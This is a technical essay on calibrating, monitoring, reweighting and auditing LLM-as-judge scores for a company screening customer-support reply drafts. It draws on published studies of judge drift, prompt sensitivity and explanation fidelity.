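Isotonic regression is more flexible than a logistic curve but needs more data. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) compared several methods and found the logistic curve the most robust default, while isotonic regression overfitted when the scores took only a few distinct values. Isotonic regression can also compress the range of scores. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used it to align a strict panel of language models with medical experts. This removed the average difference, but it raised every score while the maximum stayed at 5, so good and excellent diagnoses became harder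 to tell apart.

The company should fit the curve on, say, 400 of the labelled drafts and test it on the other 200. If the curve gives 50 test drafts a probability of about 90%, roughly 45 of them should be fit to send. Even exactly 45 would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 79% to 96%, so extra labels are most useful for drafts that score close to the threshold.

The curve can also include other information. Language models often favour long answers regardless of quality, and *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) reports that adding length to the calibration model improved the ranking of the answers.

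### Calibrating from the separate criteria

The logistic curve gives every draft with the same composite the same probability. Draft B gets 0.800 despite its wrong facts. A reply with marks of 4, 2, 4 and 1 would also get 0.800, although it is entirely accurate and its faults are a cold tone and some unanswered questions. A model that predicts the human label from the separate criterion scores can distinguish the two.

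*LLM-Rubric* (Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early method of this kind. The researchers had GPT-3.5 answer nine questions about conversations between users and a technical-help chatbot, eight about qualities such as conciseness and the use of sources, and one about the user's overall satisfaction. For each question, they recorded the probability that the model assigned to every permitted answer. A small neural network then used all these probabilities to predict how each of 24 human annotators would answer. Some of its parameters were shared across annotators and others were specific to one annotator, so it could learn, for example, that a particular person rarely gives top marks.

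Hashemi and colleagues trained the network on 741 annotations of simulated conversations and tested it on 223 real ones. On a satisfaction scale from 1 to 4, GPT-3.5's own rating had a root-mean-square error of 0.90, worse than the 0.82 from always guessing the average. Calibrating that rating alone reduced the error to 0.78, and using all nine questions reduced it to 0.42.

The paper's correlations are hard to square with such a large gain. On the simulated conversations, the network's error was 0.396, compared with 0.82 for guessing the average. If both figures come from the same pool of ratings, the correlation between predictions and ratings must be at least

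√(1 − (0.396/0.82)²) = 0.88,

but the paper gives 0.40. The figures could both be right if the correlation measures how well the network ranks conversations within each annotator's ratings. In that case, much of the gain would come from learning how each annotator uses the scale. Another result points the same way, since removing the annotator-specific parameters increased the error on real conversations to 0.60, more than removing any single question did.

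The support company has one standard for all its reviewers, so it doesn't need those parameters. With only four criteria, it can fit the logistic regression to the separate criterion scores instead of the composite.

### What calibration can and can't repair

Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, compared 17 calibration methods on scores from GPT-5 and three other judges, using five datasets that people had rated from 1 to 5. The best overall was quantile matching, which replaces a judge's score j with the human score at the same position in the distribution:

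g(j) = F_H⁻¹(F_J(j)).

Here F_J(j) is the share of the judge's scores at or below j, and F_H is the same function for the human scores. For example, if the judge gives 30% of answers a 2 or lower and people give 30% a 3 or lower, the judge's 2 becomes a 3. This mapping reduced the typical error by 31%, to 0.53 points.

The method doesn't need many labels. Across all the methods that learned from labels as they arrived, error was a median of about 9% above the lowest value reached in the same run after 100 labels, and 5% to 6% above it after 200. Calibration also made cheaper judges more competitive. Averaged over the methods, the error of the small open model GPT-OSS-20b was within 0.023 points of GPT-5's. But no method did well on the dataset that had a different rubric for each item, so a company with a fixed rubric has an advantage.

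Calibration barely changed the order of the answers. The median rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.494 both before and after. A calibration curve that only rises can't correct the order of two answers that the judge ranked wrongly. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), rescaling a fine-tuned judge's scores could not reproduce the improvement from showing a judge examples with human ratings.

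Sunkavalli tested calibration on the Brazilian essays, where the human marks had a standard deviation of about 180 points. Giving every essay the average mark would therefore produce an error of about 180, which is lower than the uncalibrated judges' average error of 191. Subtracting each judge's average offset, estimated from essays with human marks, reduced the error to 167 with 10 essays, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. A straight-line correction reduced it to 154.

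Equipercentile mapping, another name for quantile matching, still had an error of 178. Sunkavalli attributes this to overfitting, but the weak correlation between the judge's scores and the human marks could explain it by itself. If a map gives the judge's scores the same average and standard deviation σ as the human marks, its expected error is σ√(2(1 − r)), where r is the correlation. The best straight-line prediction has an error of σ√(1 − r²). With σ = 180 and r = 0.515, in the middle of the judges' range, the two formulas give 177 and 154. Quantile matching is therefore useful for getting the overall pass rate right, but a prediction that allows for the weak correlation is better for decisions about individual drafts.

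Sunkavalli set a pass mark of 600 points and looked at Amazon's Nova Lite, the strictest of the cheaper judges. Before calibration, 56% of all essays passed on the human score but failed on the judge's. Using 100 essays to correct the judge's average offset cut this to 10% but raised wrongful passes from 1% to 16%, so the judge still got 26% of the decisions wrong. Sunkavalli concludes that none of the judges should make such decisions unassisted.

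The audit is a preprint by an independent researcher, and Sunkavalli added the tests of calibration and monitoring after the pre-registration. The Brazilian human marks come from practice websites that don't identify their markers, so some of the remaining error may come from the human markers. On one set of English essays marked by trained raters, the median uncalibrated judge wrongly failed 66% of all essays by the second rater's standard, compared with 4% for the first rater.

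### When the judge changes

A calibration applies only to the judge that produced the scores. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the Brazilian essays and found a clear change in severity each time.

| Change of judge | Average change in marks (out of 1,000) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
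| Llama 3.3 70B → Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 would have seen its pupils' scores drop sharply, even if their writing hadn't changed. Staying with an old version isn't always possible, as the provider cut off access to Sonnet 4 during the study.

An anchor set can reveal such changes. It is a fixed collection of items with trusted human scores that the judge regularly re-scores. *Who Drifted* (2026) describes a system that mixes anchors in with the new items. If the support company's average composite falls while the anchor scores stay the same, the drafts have probably got worse, but if the anchor scores fall too, the judge has changed.

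In Sunkavalli's simulations, re-scoring 20 essays detected each of the four largest shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the 19-point shift took about 100 essays. Calibrating both versions on 100 essays removed the false 133-point decline on average, although a single calibration could still be off by about 13 points in either direction.

If a new version lowered every draft's composite by 0.05, the company could keep its old decisions by lowering the threshold to 0.73. But a change in the average can hide other problems. Zhang and Yang (2026) found this in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* when they compared old and new versions of three open models on machine-learning research proposals.

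Qwen 3.6 was about 0.3 standard deviations more lenient than Qwen 3.5, and recalibration could largely correct the average. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, and every correction the researchers tried made the match worse. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, though it wrote specific comments on each one.

Zhang and Yang propose checking a new judge with about 200 calls on anchors before using it. If more than half the scores are identical, or the judge barely separates good anchors from flawed ones, the company shouldn't use it. If switching judges changes the order of the anchors more than scoring them twice with either judge does, the company should keep the old judge or re-score everything. If none of these problems appears but more than 10% of decisions at the threshold change, it should recalibrate. Zhang and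 Yang set these limits after seeing some of their data, so the limits are a starting point.

They then applied the test to OpenAI's move from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, and it recommended recalibration. On a larger set of proposals, the two versions disagreed on 33% of decisions at the threshold. Recalibration reduced this to 19%.

The support company could keep 100 anchor drafts, including many that score near 0.78, and re-score them every week and before any model change. It should compare the scores on each of the four criteria as well as the composite, since a stricter accuracy score and a more lenient tone score could cancel out. Anchors can't show whether customers have started asking about a new product that the judge handles badly, so the company also needs fresh human labels.

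### How noise reaches the decision

The same judge can also give different marks to the same draft on different runs. If the noise in criterion k has standard deviation σₖ, and the noise in criteria j and k has correlation ρⱼₖ, the variance of the composite is

Var(S) = Σ wₖ²σₖ² + 2 Σ wⱼwₖρⱼₖσⱼσₖ,

where the second sum runs over every pair of criteria. Suppose the noise is 0.10 on each criterion, or 0.4 of a mark on the scale from 0 to 4. If the errors are independent, all the correlations are zero and the composite has a standard error of

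0.10 × √(0.40² + 0.25² + 0.25² + 0.10²) = 0.10 × √0.295 = 0.054.

If the criteria share the same error completely, for instance through a strong halo effect, nothing cancels out and the standard error is 0.10.

Draft B's score of 0.80 is only 0.02 above the threshold of 0.78. If 0.80 is its average over many runs and the errors follow a normal distribution, it will fall below the threshold on about 36% of re-scorings if the errors are independent and 42% if they are fully shared. For Draft A, with an average of 0.825, the figures are 20% and 33%. Whether a customer's reply goes out or waits could therefore depend on when the judge scored it.

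More precise marking helps most on the criteria with large weights. If the errors are independent, halving the noise in the accuracy score would lower the composite's standard error from 0.054 to 0.042, while halving the noise in the tone score would make almost no difference.

The company could also score each draft several times and average the results. Four runs with independent errors would halve the standard error to 0.027, and Draft B would then fall below the threshold 23% of the time. But averaging doesn't remove an error that the judge makes on every run. In Sunkavalli's audit, every judge reached the usual standard of consistency within one or two runs, but on three of the four English essay sets, even the best judge was further from a human rater's marks than the other human rater was.

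A human decision is safer for drafts close to the threshold. The company already reviews everything below 0.78, so it only needs to extend review to a band above that score. With a standard error of 0.054, a draft whose average composite is exactly 0.78 would score above 0.85 on only 10% of runs. A band from 0.78 to 0.85 would send both A and B to a person. If the errors were fully shared, the band would have to reach 0.91. A system that automatically rejects low scores needs a similar band below the threshold.

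The fitted curve already allows for random noise on average, because the scores used to fit it were noisy too. The band protects against decisions that would change on another run, and against errors in the curve. It also adds reviews, so the company has to decide how much that protection is worth.

Sending uncertain cases to a second language model is cheaper than human review but achieves much less. Rao and Callison-Burch tested this with two classifiers that passed their least confident verdicts to a language model. Even when the cut-off was chosen in hindsight, the combination beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points, because the judges tended to make the same mistakes. Human review also gives the company new labels in the uncertain band, where it most needs them to refit the curve.

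## Change decisions by changing weights rather than prompts

The support company will find decisions it wants to change, however carefully it sets its threshold. For example, Draft B went out with wrong facts. The company could rewrite the judge's prompt to make it stricter about facts, or it could keep the prompt and give accuracy more weight. If it has kept the judge's marks, it can work out what it would have decided on every past draft under new weights, without calling the judge again.

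The steps are:

1. Store the criterion marks for every draft, together with the text, the prompt and the exact version of the judge.
2. Choose new weights and recompute all the composites.
3. List every draft whose outcome changes, or flips, in either direction.
4. Read the drafts on the list and decide whether each flip is an improvement.
5. Compare the old and new weights on labelled drafts that nobody used to choose the new ones.
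6. Refit the calibration curve and reset the threshold, because a composite of 0.78 may no longer mean a 90% chance of being fit to send.
7. Save the new weights under a version number, with the date, the reason for the change and the list of flips.

*StoreBench* (2026), which tests how well AI agents run a shop, uses the same arithmetic to check its ranking of seven models. Its composite gives a weight of 0.7 to business results, 0.2 to reliability and 0.1 to continuity. Because the composite is a weighted sum, a model's average score under any other weights can be calculated from its average component scores. Under the original weights, Gemini 3.8 Flash leads GPT-5.6 Sol by 0.552 to 0.538. Changing the weights to 0.5 for business results and 0.4 for reliability puts GPT-5.6 Sol ahead by 0.619 to 0.608, while the other five models keep their places. The two models would tie if about 0.11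 of the weight moved from business results to reliability.

The benchmark doesn't recompute its pass rates, because its thresholds fit the original weights. Averages wouldn't be enough to recompute them, since two models with the same average can have different numbers of runs above a threshold. The support company therefore needs the marks for each draft, not just monthly averages.

All the stored marks should also come from the same version of the same judge. Zhang and Yang found that a new version of a judge can change the order of items in ways that no overall correction can undo. Recording the model's name may not rule out a version change. Several names in Sunkavalli's audit were aliases that a provider could point to a different model, so Sunkavalli had every judge score the same 12 essays at the start, middle and end of data collection.

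### Which decisions flip

If the company moves an amount δ of weight from criterion i to criterion j, each composite changes by

ΔS = δ(xⱼ − xᵢ).

In the first example, moving 0.10 of the weight from completeness to accuracy lowered Draft B's score to 0.75. The same change raises Draft A's score from 0.825 to 0.875 and leaves Draft C's at 0.75.

A shift of δ between these two criteria changes B's score to 0.80 − 0.5δ, which is below 0.78 whenever δ is greater than 0.04, so the company could have blocked B with less than half the change. No composite can move by more than δ, so a shift of 0.10 can only flip drafts that scored between 0.68 and 0.88.

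If accuracy, completeness and tone are each marked from 0 to 4 and policy compliance is marked yes or no, a draft can receive any of 250 combinations of marks. Moving 0.10 of weight from completeness to accuracy changes the decision for ten of them, all with a yes for policy compliance.

| Accuracy | Completeness | Tone | Old composite | New composite | New outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 0.800 | 0.750 | waits for review |
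| 3 | 4 | 0 | 0.800 | 0.775 | waits for review |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 0.775 | 0.800 | sent |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 0.775 | 0.825 | sent |
| 4 | 1 | 0, 1 or 2 | 0.713 to 0.763 | 0.788 to 0.838 | sent |
| 4 | 0 | 2, 3 or 4 | 0.700 to 0.750 | 0.800 to 0.850 | sent |

The change blocks drafts like B, but it also releases polite, accurate replies that don't answer any of the customer's questions. A manager who had checked only Drafts A, B and C would have missed this.

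Taking 0.05 from tone instead works better. B then scores 0.775 and waits, and only three other combinations flip. All three are rather cold replies that the system now sends, and each answers at least some of the customer's questions. The stored drafts would show how often each combination occurs, which matters more than how many combinations flip.

The flips are also the only drafts the company needs to label when it compares two sets of weights, because both sets make the same decision on every other draft. If reviewers judge 20 of 30 flips to be improvements, that is encouraging but not conclusive, because chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 10% of the time.

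### What a new prompt can change

Changing the weights leaves every mark as it was, but changing the prompt can alter any mark the judge gives in the same call. Suppose the company scores all four criteria together and adds "check every fact against the order record" under accuracy. The judge's prompt for tone and completeness has then changed too, and Draft A's completeness mark might drop from 2 to 1 as a side effect. Its composite would fall from 0.825 to 0.763, and a reply with no factual errors would be held for review. The company can find this out only by scoring the drafts again.

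*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) measured how much a judge's verdict on one criterion depends on the other criteria in the prompt. Each judge scored the criteria in separate calls and then all together in a single call. On medical conversations with up to ten yes-or-no criteria, Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict both ways on 88.7% of criteria, but all the verdicts matched on only 36% of conversations. Random variation explains little of this difference, because the judges gave the same verdict at least 98% of the time when they repeated an evaluation. Changing the order of the criteria could also change a verdict.

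Short rubrics have this problem too. One test was closer to the support company's rubric, with three fixed criteria marked from 1 to 5. On it, Qwen3-32B gave the same mark both ways 70.1% of the time. The models tested were open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, so larger judges may do better. Marking each criterion in a separate call avoids the problem, because an edit to the accuracy prompt can't affect the tone mark.

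Even when a criterion is scored in a separate call, editing its wording can shift its scores more than the designer intended. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) gave 25 judges 880 items, each with two differently worded instructions for the same task. They repeated each instruction to see how often a judge disagreed with itself, then measured how much further agreement fell when the wording changed. They excluded cases where a judge's agreement with itself was below 90%.

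| Task | Extra loss of agreement from rewording (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 | 18.1 |
| Deciding whether a statement is true | 5.7 |
| Choosing the response that people preferred | 4.5 |
| Choosing the more relevant passage | 3.4 |

Several judges came from the same company and may share weaknesses. After allowing for this, Bellibatlu and colleagues could conclude that the loss was greater than 2 points only for coherence and factuality. Nobody independently checked that the paired instructions meant the same thing, so some of the loss could be a reasonable response to a difference in meaning.

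That problem also affects a larger experiment. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) compared five wordings of each prompt across five models and 12 datasets. One prompt asks whether a response is "understandable", and its paraphrase asks whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend", which is arguably a higher standard. Still, ten people who worked from the reworded instructions agreed far better than the models did, with a kappa of 0.80 compared with the models' average of 0.40 in the paper's breakdown by task. (The text also gives an overall figure of 0.24.) When the models repeated an identical prompt, kappa was 0.89.

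The new wordings sometimes changed which model came out best. When judges marked the correctness of four models' answers to reading questions, GPT-4o ranked from first to third and Qwen3.6-Plus from first to fourth, depending on the wording. On one set of everyday conversations, all five wordings gave the same ranking. Each test used only 100 answers, so models of similar quality could easily swap places. Correlation with human ratings hardly changed, and the best wording beat the default by at most 0.02. A company that checked only that correlation wouldn't notice that many individual marks had changed.

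Stronger judges may be less sensitive to rewording. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) rewrote the safety policy that judges apply to AI agents' actions, and three annotators checked that the main rewrites kept its meaning. For four inexpensive judges, these rewrites flipped up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the judge's own noise. Moving the exceptions to the front of the policy had the largest effect on three of them. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, showed no flips beyond its noise.

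When Weng and colleagues replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, the four judges changed between 32% and 71% of their verdicts, nearly all in the expected direction. Editing a prompt can therefore move verdicts the way the designer intends, but the size of the effect is hard to predict.

Sometimes an edit has too little effect. In an experiment in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a small model rewrote medical criteria to mean the opposite. The judge's verdict should have flipped every time, but it flipped for only 16.8% of Gemma's responses and 32.2% of Llama's. Some rewrites may not have reversed the meaning, since the researchers checked them only informally.

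A judge's marks can depend on the numbers on a scale as well as the words. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbering of rubric levels but kept their descriptions, then converted the marks back to the original scale. Across 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, the judge never agreed with its original marks more than it did when rerun with the original numbering, and it often agreed less. A company that renumbers its scale should therefore treat the result as a new prompt.

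### How the two methods compare

No study seems to have compared a small change of weights with a small change of prompt on the same unwanted decisions. The closest comparison comes from Cao and colleagues, who adapted four judges to match reference labels. For each judge and dataset, they picked the six attributes that best predicted the labels. They then either named these attributes in the judge's rubric or had the judge give a separate verdict on each and learned weights for those verdicts. The table gives the percentage of unseen pairs on which each method picked the right response.

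| Judge | Original prompt | Rubric with six attributes | Learned weights for the same six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.8 | 66.8 | 68.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.7 | 68.1 | 70.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.8 | 73.3 | 73.3 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66.9 | 68.1 | 70.7 |

The rubric listed the attributes but not their importance, whereas the weights came from thousands of labelled pairs. Instructing the judge to count accuracy four times as much as tone might have worked better. The strongest judge gained as much from the rubric as from the weights, which suggests that the advantage of reweighting could shrink as judges improve.

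The rubric also made the judges' choices harder to explain. Cao and colleagues used a weighted sum of each judge's original attribute verdicts to predict its overall choices. Adding the rubric to the prompt lowered the accuracy of these predictions by 2.6 to 3.5 points for all four judges, so new weights on the original verdicts do not fully explain the new choices.

New weights also take less work to test than a new prompt. With 8,000 stored drafts and four criteria, the company can try 100 sets of weights on an ordinary computer in moments. Testing one new prompt for accuracy on the same drafts takes 8,000 calls, and the company must then recalibrate the score.

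### What no set of weights can do

Weights can only combine the marks that the judge has already given. Two drafts with the same four marks get the same composite whatever the weights. If one of them asks the customer to email a card number and no criterion covers security, the company has to add a security criterion and have the judge score it.

Changing the weights also can't fix a criterion that the judge scores wrongly. If the judge had missed the errors in Draft B, B would have had full marks on every criterion and a composite of 1 under any weights. For a draft with lower marks on other criteria, more weight on accuracy would make the same mistake worse by raising the inaccurate draft's score. Fixing the mistake requires a clearer prompt or a better judge.

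One set of weights also cannot express a rule that depends on context. Tone may matter much more to a customer cancelling a dead relative's order than to one asking for the opening hours. In Cao and colleagues' data, the wordier response tended to be preferred in one dataset and rejected in another. The company could use different weights for different kinds of message, but it would need a reliable way to classify the messages and enough labelled drafts to test each set of weights.

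Cao and colleagues suggest that this limit may explain why fine-tuning, which changes the judge itself, was 1.4 to 3.5 points more accurate than reweighting for three of the four judges with all the training labels. Reweighting was more accurate for all four with 256 labels per dataset.

There is a limit even when the criteria are right, the marks are correct and the context never changes. Take three options with scores of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45) on two criteria. If the first criterion has weight w and the second has 1 − w, the composites are

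w, 1 − w and 0.45.

Since w and 1 − w add up to 1, at least one of them is 0.5 or more. One of the lopsided options therefore beats the balanced one, whatever the weights. A threshold doesn't help, because any threshold low enough to pass the balanced option also passes at least one of the lopsided ones.

The balanced option loses even though neither lopsided option beats it on both criteria. The average of the two lopsided options, (0.5, 0.5), does beat it on both, and an option can't have the highest weighted sum if some average of the other options is better on every criterion. If the balanced option scored (0.55, 0.55), it would win under equal weights.

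Someone who thinks (0.45, 0.45) should win needs a different rule. With equal weights, the geometric mean gives it 0.45 and the other two 0. Only the balanced option passes a gate that requires at least 0.3 on each criterion. Whether it should win depends on the use, since a reply that is partly right and partly complete may be no more fit to send than the other two.

### The risk of tuning weights to get an answer

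Because trying new weights takes so little work, a team can keep adjusting them until it gets the result it wanted. With few drafts, it will almost always succeed. Suppose four drafts each get full marks on a different criterion and half marks on the other three. A draft's composite is 0.5 + 0.5w, where w is the weight on its strong criterion. If the threshold for release is 0.60, a manager can release any one or more of the drafts by dividing the weight equally among the chosen drafts' strong criteria. The chosen drafts then score at least 0.625 and the others score 0.50. Finding weights that reproduce the manager's choices is therefore no evidence that the weights are right.

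Fitting weights to too few labels can make a judge worse. When Cao and colleagues fitted 87 weights to 32 labelled pairs per dataset, two of the four judges became slightly less accurate than without adaptation. With 256 pairs, all four improved, by 1.7 to 4.1 points. The company has only four weights to fit, so it needs fewer labels, but a handful of complaints isn't enough.

More labels don't guarantee that reweighting will improve accuracy. On JudgeBench, a benchmark with 463 training pairs, the average accuracy of the 21 judges fell from 73.2% to 70.9% after reweighting, and Kimi K3's fell from 93.5% to 80.5%. Overfitting may be the cause, or Kimi K3's overall verdict may have reflected something that no weighted sum of its attribute verdicts could reproduce.

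*Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) fits weights for judging coding agents' unfinished work without changing the text of the criteria. As safeguards, it looks for weights that rank past attempts correctly even after small disturbances to the judge's scores, and it limits how many criteria can have a weight above zero. The printed formula for the disturbances adds the same amount to every score, which would leave the order unchanged, so the disturbances presumably differ between scores.

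A held-out test protects the company only if the company uses it sparingly. With 200 labelled drafts and 90% of decisions correct, the standard error is about 2 percentage points. If a manager tries 20 equally good sets of weights and keeps the one that scores highest, its measured accuracy will be about 4 points too high on average, assuming the sets' errors are independent. The bias would be smaller in practice, because similar weights make similar errors on the same drafts. It is safer to choose the weights on one set of drafts, write down the reason for the choice, and use the held-out set once.

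Reporting results under several reasonable formulas also makes it harder to hide that a formula was chosen for its result. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026) reports results for Korean essays by students and four language models under the original total and four alternatives. The students' average was the lowest under all five, but the order of the language models varied, so a claim about which model writes best would depend on the formula.

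### Formulas that changed after monitoring

Lung allocation in the United States shows why the company should look at flips in particular groups as well as in total. Since March 2023, a weighted sum called the Composite Allocation Score has ranked patients waiting for a lung. The score is out of 100 and includes medical urgency, expected survival after the transplant and several other factors, with blood type originally worth up to 5 points. Patients with type O blood need these points because they can receive lungs only from type O donors, and those lungs are compatible with patients of every blood type.

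The previous system gave priority to patients with the same blood type as the donor. The new score replaced that priority with points, and early monitoring showed that type O patients were at a disadvantage. In September 2023, about six months after the launch, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which sets the rules, gave them more points.

Facebook took longer to correct the formula that ranks posts in its users' feeds. From 2017, an emoji reaction such as "love" or "angry" counted as much as five likes. Its data scientists confirmed in 2019 that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, according to internal documents that the Washington Post reported on in 2021. Facebook cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero in September 2020. The documents indicate that users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence and used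 the site as much as before.

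## Audit the score and explain a decision

The changes to lung allocation and to Facebook's feed were possible because people could look back at what the formulas had favoured. The support company needs to be able to do the same for a single draft, so that if a customer complains that a reply took two days, somebody can work out why the system held it.

Suppose the company has adopted its first set of revised weights: 0.50 for accuracy, 0.15 for completeness, 0.25 for policy compliance and 0.10 for tone. The example leaves out the policy gate to keep the arithmetic simple. The log entry for Draft B could look like this.

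| What to record | Entry for Draft B |
|---|---|
| Item | The draft, the customer's message, and the order record, product page and policy that the judge saw |
| Rubric | Version number and the full wording of every criterion and level |
| Judge | Exact model version, prompts, temperature and raw output |
| Criterion scores | Accuracy 2, completeness 4, policy compliance 4, tone 4 |
| Evidence | Battery life given as 40 hours (product page: 24); delivery date given as 3 May (order record: 8 May) |
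| Weights | 0.50, 0.15, 0.25, 0.10, with version number and the name of the person who approved them |
| Rule | Weighted sum of marks divided by 4; full marks for policy compliance if no policy applies |
| Threshold and outcome | 0.78; composite 0.75; held for review |

The company must store the marks, because running the judge again may produce different ones. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) cites an experiment by Ayyagari that ran four judges ten times each at temperature zero, the least random setting. Between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts still changed, mostly on close calls. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that an average of 13.6% of verdicts flipped at a temperature of 1.0. In Sunkavalli's audit, temperature accounted for 38% to 100% of the variation between repeated scores, depending on the judge, but barely affected how harsh each judge was on average.

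The prompt and the scale belong in the log for a similar reason. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) varied the design of ten judges on two tasks. When the judges classified 600 answers as accurate or not, more detailed prompts lowered leniency by 28.9 percentage points, and switching models changed it by up to 56.1 points, although accuracy rarely changed. *Behind Aggregate Scores* points out that the study did not rerun identical prompts for comparison, but random variation is unlikely to explain changes this large.

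### Explain one decision with its numbers

Anyone with the log can work out where a draft lost points. The loss on criterion k is wₖ(1 − xₖ), and the losses add up to 1 − S. For Draft B, the loss on accuracy is 0.50 × (1 − 2/4) = 0.25 and the other losses are zero, so accuracy accounts for all the lost points.

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change that would have reversed the decision. One more level of accuracy would raise B's composite to 0.875, and the reply would go out. The reviewer could read, "Held because the battery life and delivery date are wrong. With at most one minor error, it would have been sent." This is more useful than the composite alone because the reviewer learns what to correct.

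Draft B is an easy case because only one criterion fell short. Another draft might also score 0.75, but with losses on three criteria.

| Criterion | Mark | Points lost | Composite with one more level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 3 | 0.125 | 0.875 (sent) |
| Completeness | 2 | 0.075 | 0.7875 (sent) |
| Policy compliance | 4 | 0 | no higher level |
| Tone | 2 | 0.050 | 0.775 (held) |

The largest loss is on accuracy, but raising completeness by one level would also be enough to change the decision, even though it would improve the composite by less. An explanation that mentions only accuracy would leave out this option.

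The main reason can also change with the point of comparison. The table compares the draft with a perfect one. Suppose instead that we compare it with drafts just above the threshold, which average 0.80 for accuracy, 0.70 for completeness and 0.50 for tone, with full marks for policy. This draft is behind them by 0.50 × 0.05 = 0.025 on accuracy and by 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.030 on completeness, so completeness becomes the main reason. Both answers are correct, but the company should choose one point of comparison in advance and use it for every draft.

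These explanations treat the criterion scores and weights as given. An auditor has to check separately whether the program applied the formula correctly, whether the criterion scores are right, and whether the criteria and weights are justified. The auditor can use the log to check only the first of these.

### Was the formula applied correctly?

An independently written program can recompute every composite from the stored marks and weights and compare the results with the logged scores and outcomes. Typical faults are an old set of weights, a mark divided by the wrong maximum, or a missing mark treated as zero.

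The auditor should also check what happened to each draft afterwards, since the system may have sent a held draft even if the composite was correct. If the screen rounds a composite of 0.775 to 0.78, a reviewer may think that the system held a draft that passed.

### Are the criterion scores right?

Human reviewers need to re-score a sample of drafts without seeing the judge's marks. The auditor should then apply the same formula to the reviewers' marks and count how many outcomes change. If the reviewers give Draft B a 3 for accuracy, for example, it should have gone out. The sample should be random, so that it gives a fair estimate of how often outcomes stay the same across all drafts. If 90 of 100 stay the same, the overall rate could plausibly be between about 83% and 94%.

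Consistent scores don't replace this check. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) points out that a judge that calls every reply compliant would be perfectly consistent and useless, so the paper tests judges on 49 cases with known answers, covering clear violations, compliant responses and borderline cases. The cases cover five regulatory criteria, with about ten for each. A judge that got nine out of ten right could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 60% to 98%, so the support company would need more cases.

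Agreement with human labels can mislead too. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) reports that judges blind to the property in question could still reproduce 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets. The paper recommends testing a judge with edits that should change the verdict and edits that shouldn't, and proves that doing well on one kind guarantees nothing about the other. The support company could put a wrong delivery date into Draft A, which should lower the accuracy mark, then replace the greeting with an equally polite one, which should leave every mark the same.

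The auditor can test the judge's stated reasons in a similar way. A program can first check that every passage the judge quotes is in the draft. This catches invented evidence, but a real error may still have had no effect on the mark. The auditor can test for that by correcting the battery life and delivery date in Draft B and running the judge again several times. If the accuracy mark stays at 2 and a person finds no other errors, the stated reasons didn't explain the mark, and the reviewer was given a false explanation. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) warns that judges' outputs often look coherent and plausible when they are wrong, so reading the reasons is a poor way to test them.

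### When criterion scores don't explain the verdict

Some systems ask a judge for both criterion scores and an overall verdict, act on the verdict, and present the scores as the reasons for it. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the scores explain the verdict, using Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions on which a judge compares each model's answer with a baseline answer.

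The four judges compared answers on the five criteria from *Style Outweighs Substance*, which included correctness and style. The prompt then told them to consider how much each criterion should matter in that domain and to give an overall verdict on a five-point scale. For each judge, the researchers fitted the regression

o = β₀ + β₁f₁ + … + β₅f₅ + ε,

where o is the overall verdict, f₁ to f₅ are the criterion scores, the βs are the fitted weights and ε is whatever the scores leave unexplained. They also fitted a version with squares and products of the scores, in case a judge combined them in a more complicated way. The table shows how much of the variation in verdicts each version explained.

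| Judge | Weighted sum | With squares and products | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.3% | 73.8% | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 51.8% | 55.4% | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 45.9% | 48.1% | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 36.9–37.6% | 39.4–40.0% | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 26.0% | 29.2% | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 6.8–10.1% | 9.5–12.6% | 87.4–90.5% |

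Averages can hide the problem. When Feuer and colleagues converted GPT-4o-mini's verdicts into the benchmark's final rankings, the criterion scores explained 99.8% of the variation, because differences between individual verdicts largely disappear in a ranking built from hundreds of them. A person who asks about one decision needs an explanation of that decision, which a strong relationship in the averages doesn't provide.

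The unexplained part has causes other than inconsistency. The prompt let the judges weigh the criteria differently by domain, so even a judge that followed it perfectly wouldn't fit a single set of weights. The five-point scale also loses detail, and the researchers counted a verdict as "no preference" when their program couldn't extract an answer. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) treats the unexplained part as implicit bias, but the regression can't show that it is. The four judges were also fairly weak, so stronger models may do better, and all the results come from one benchmark.

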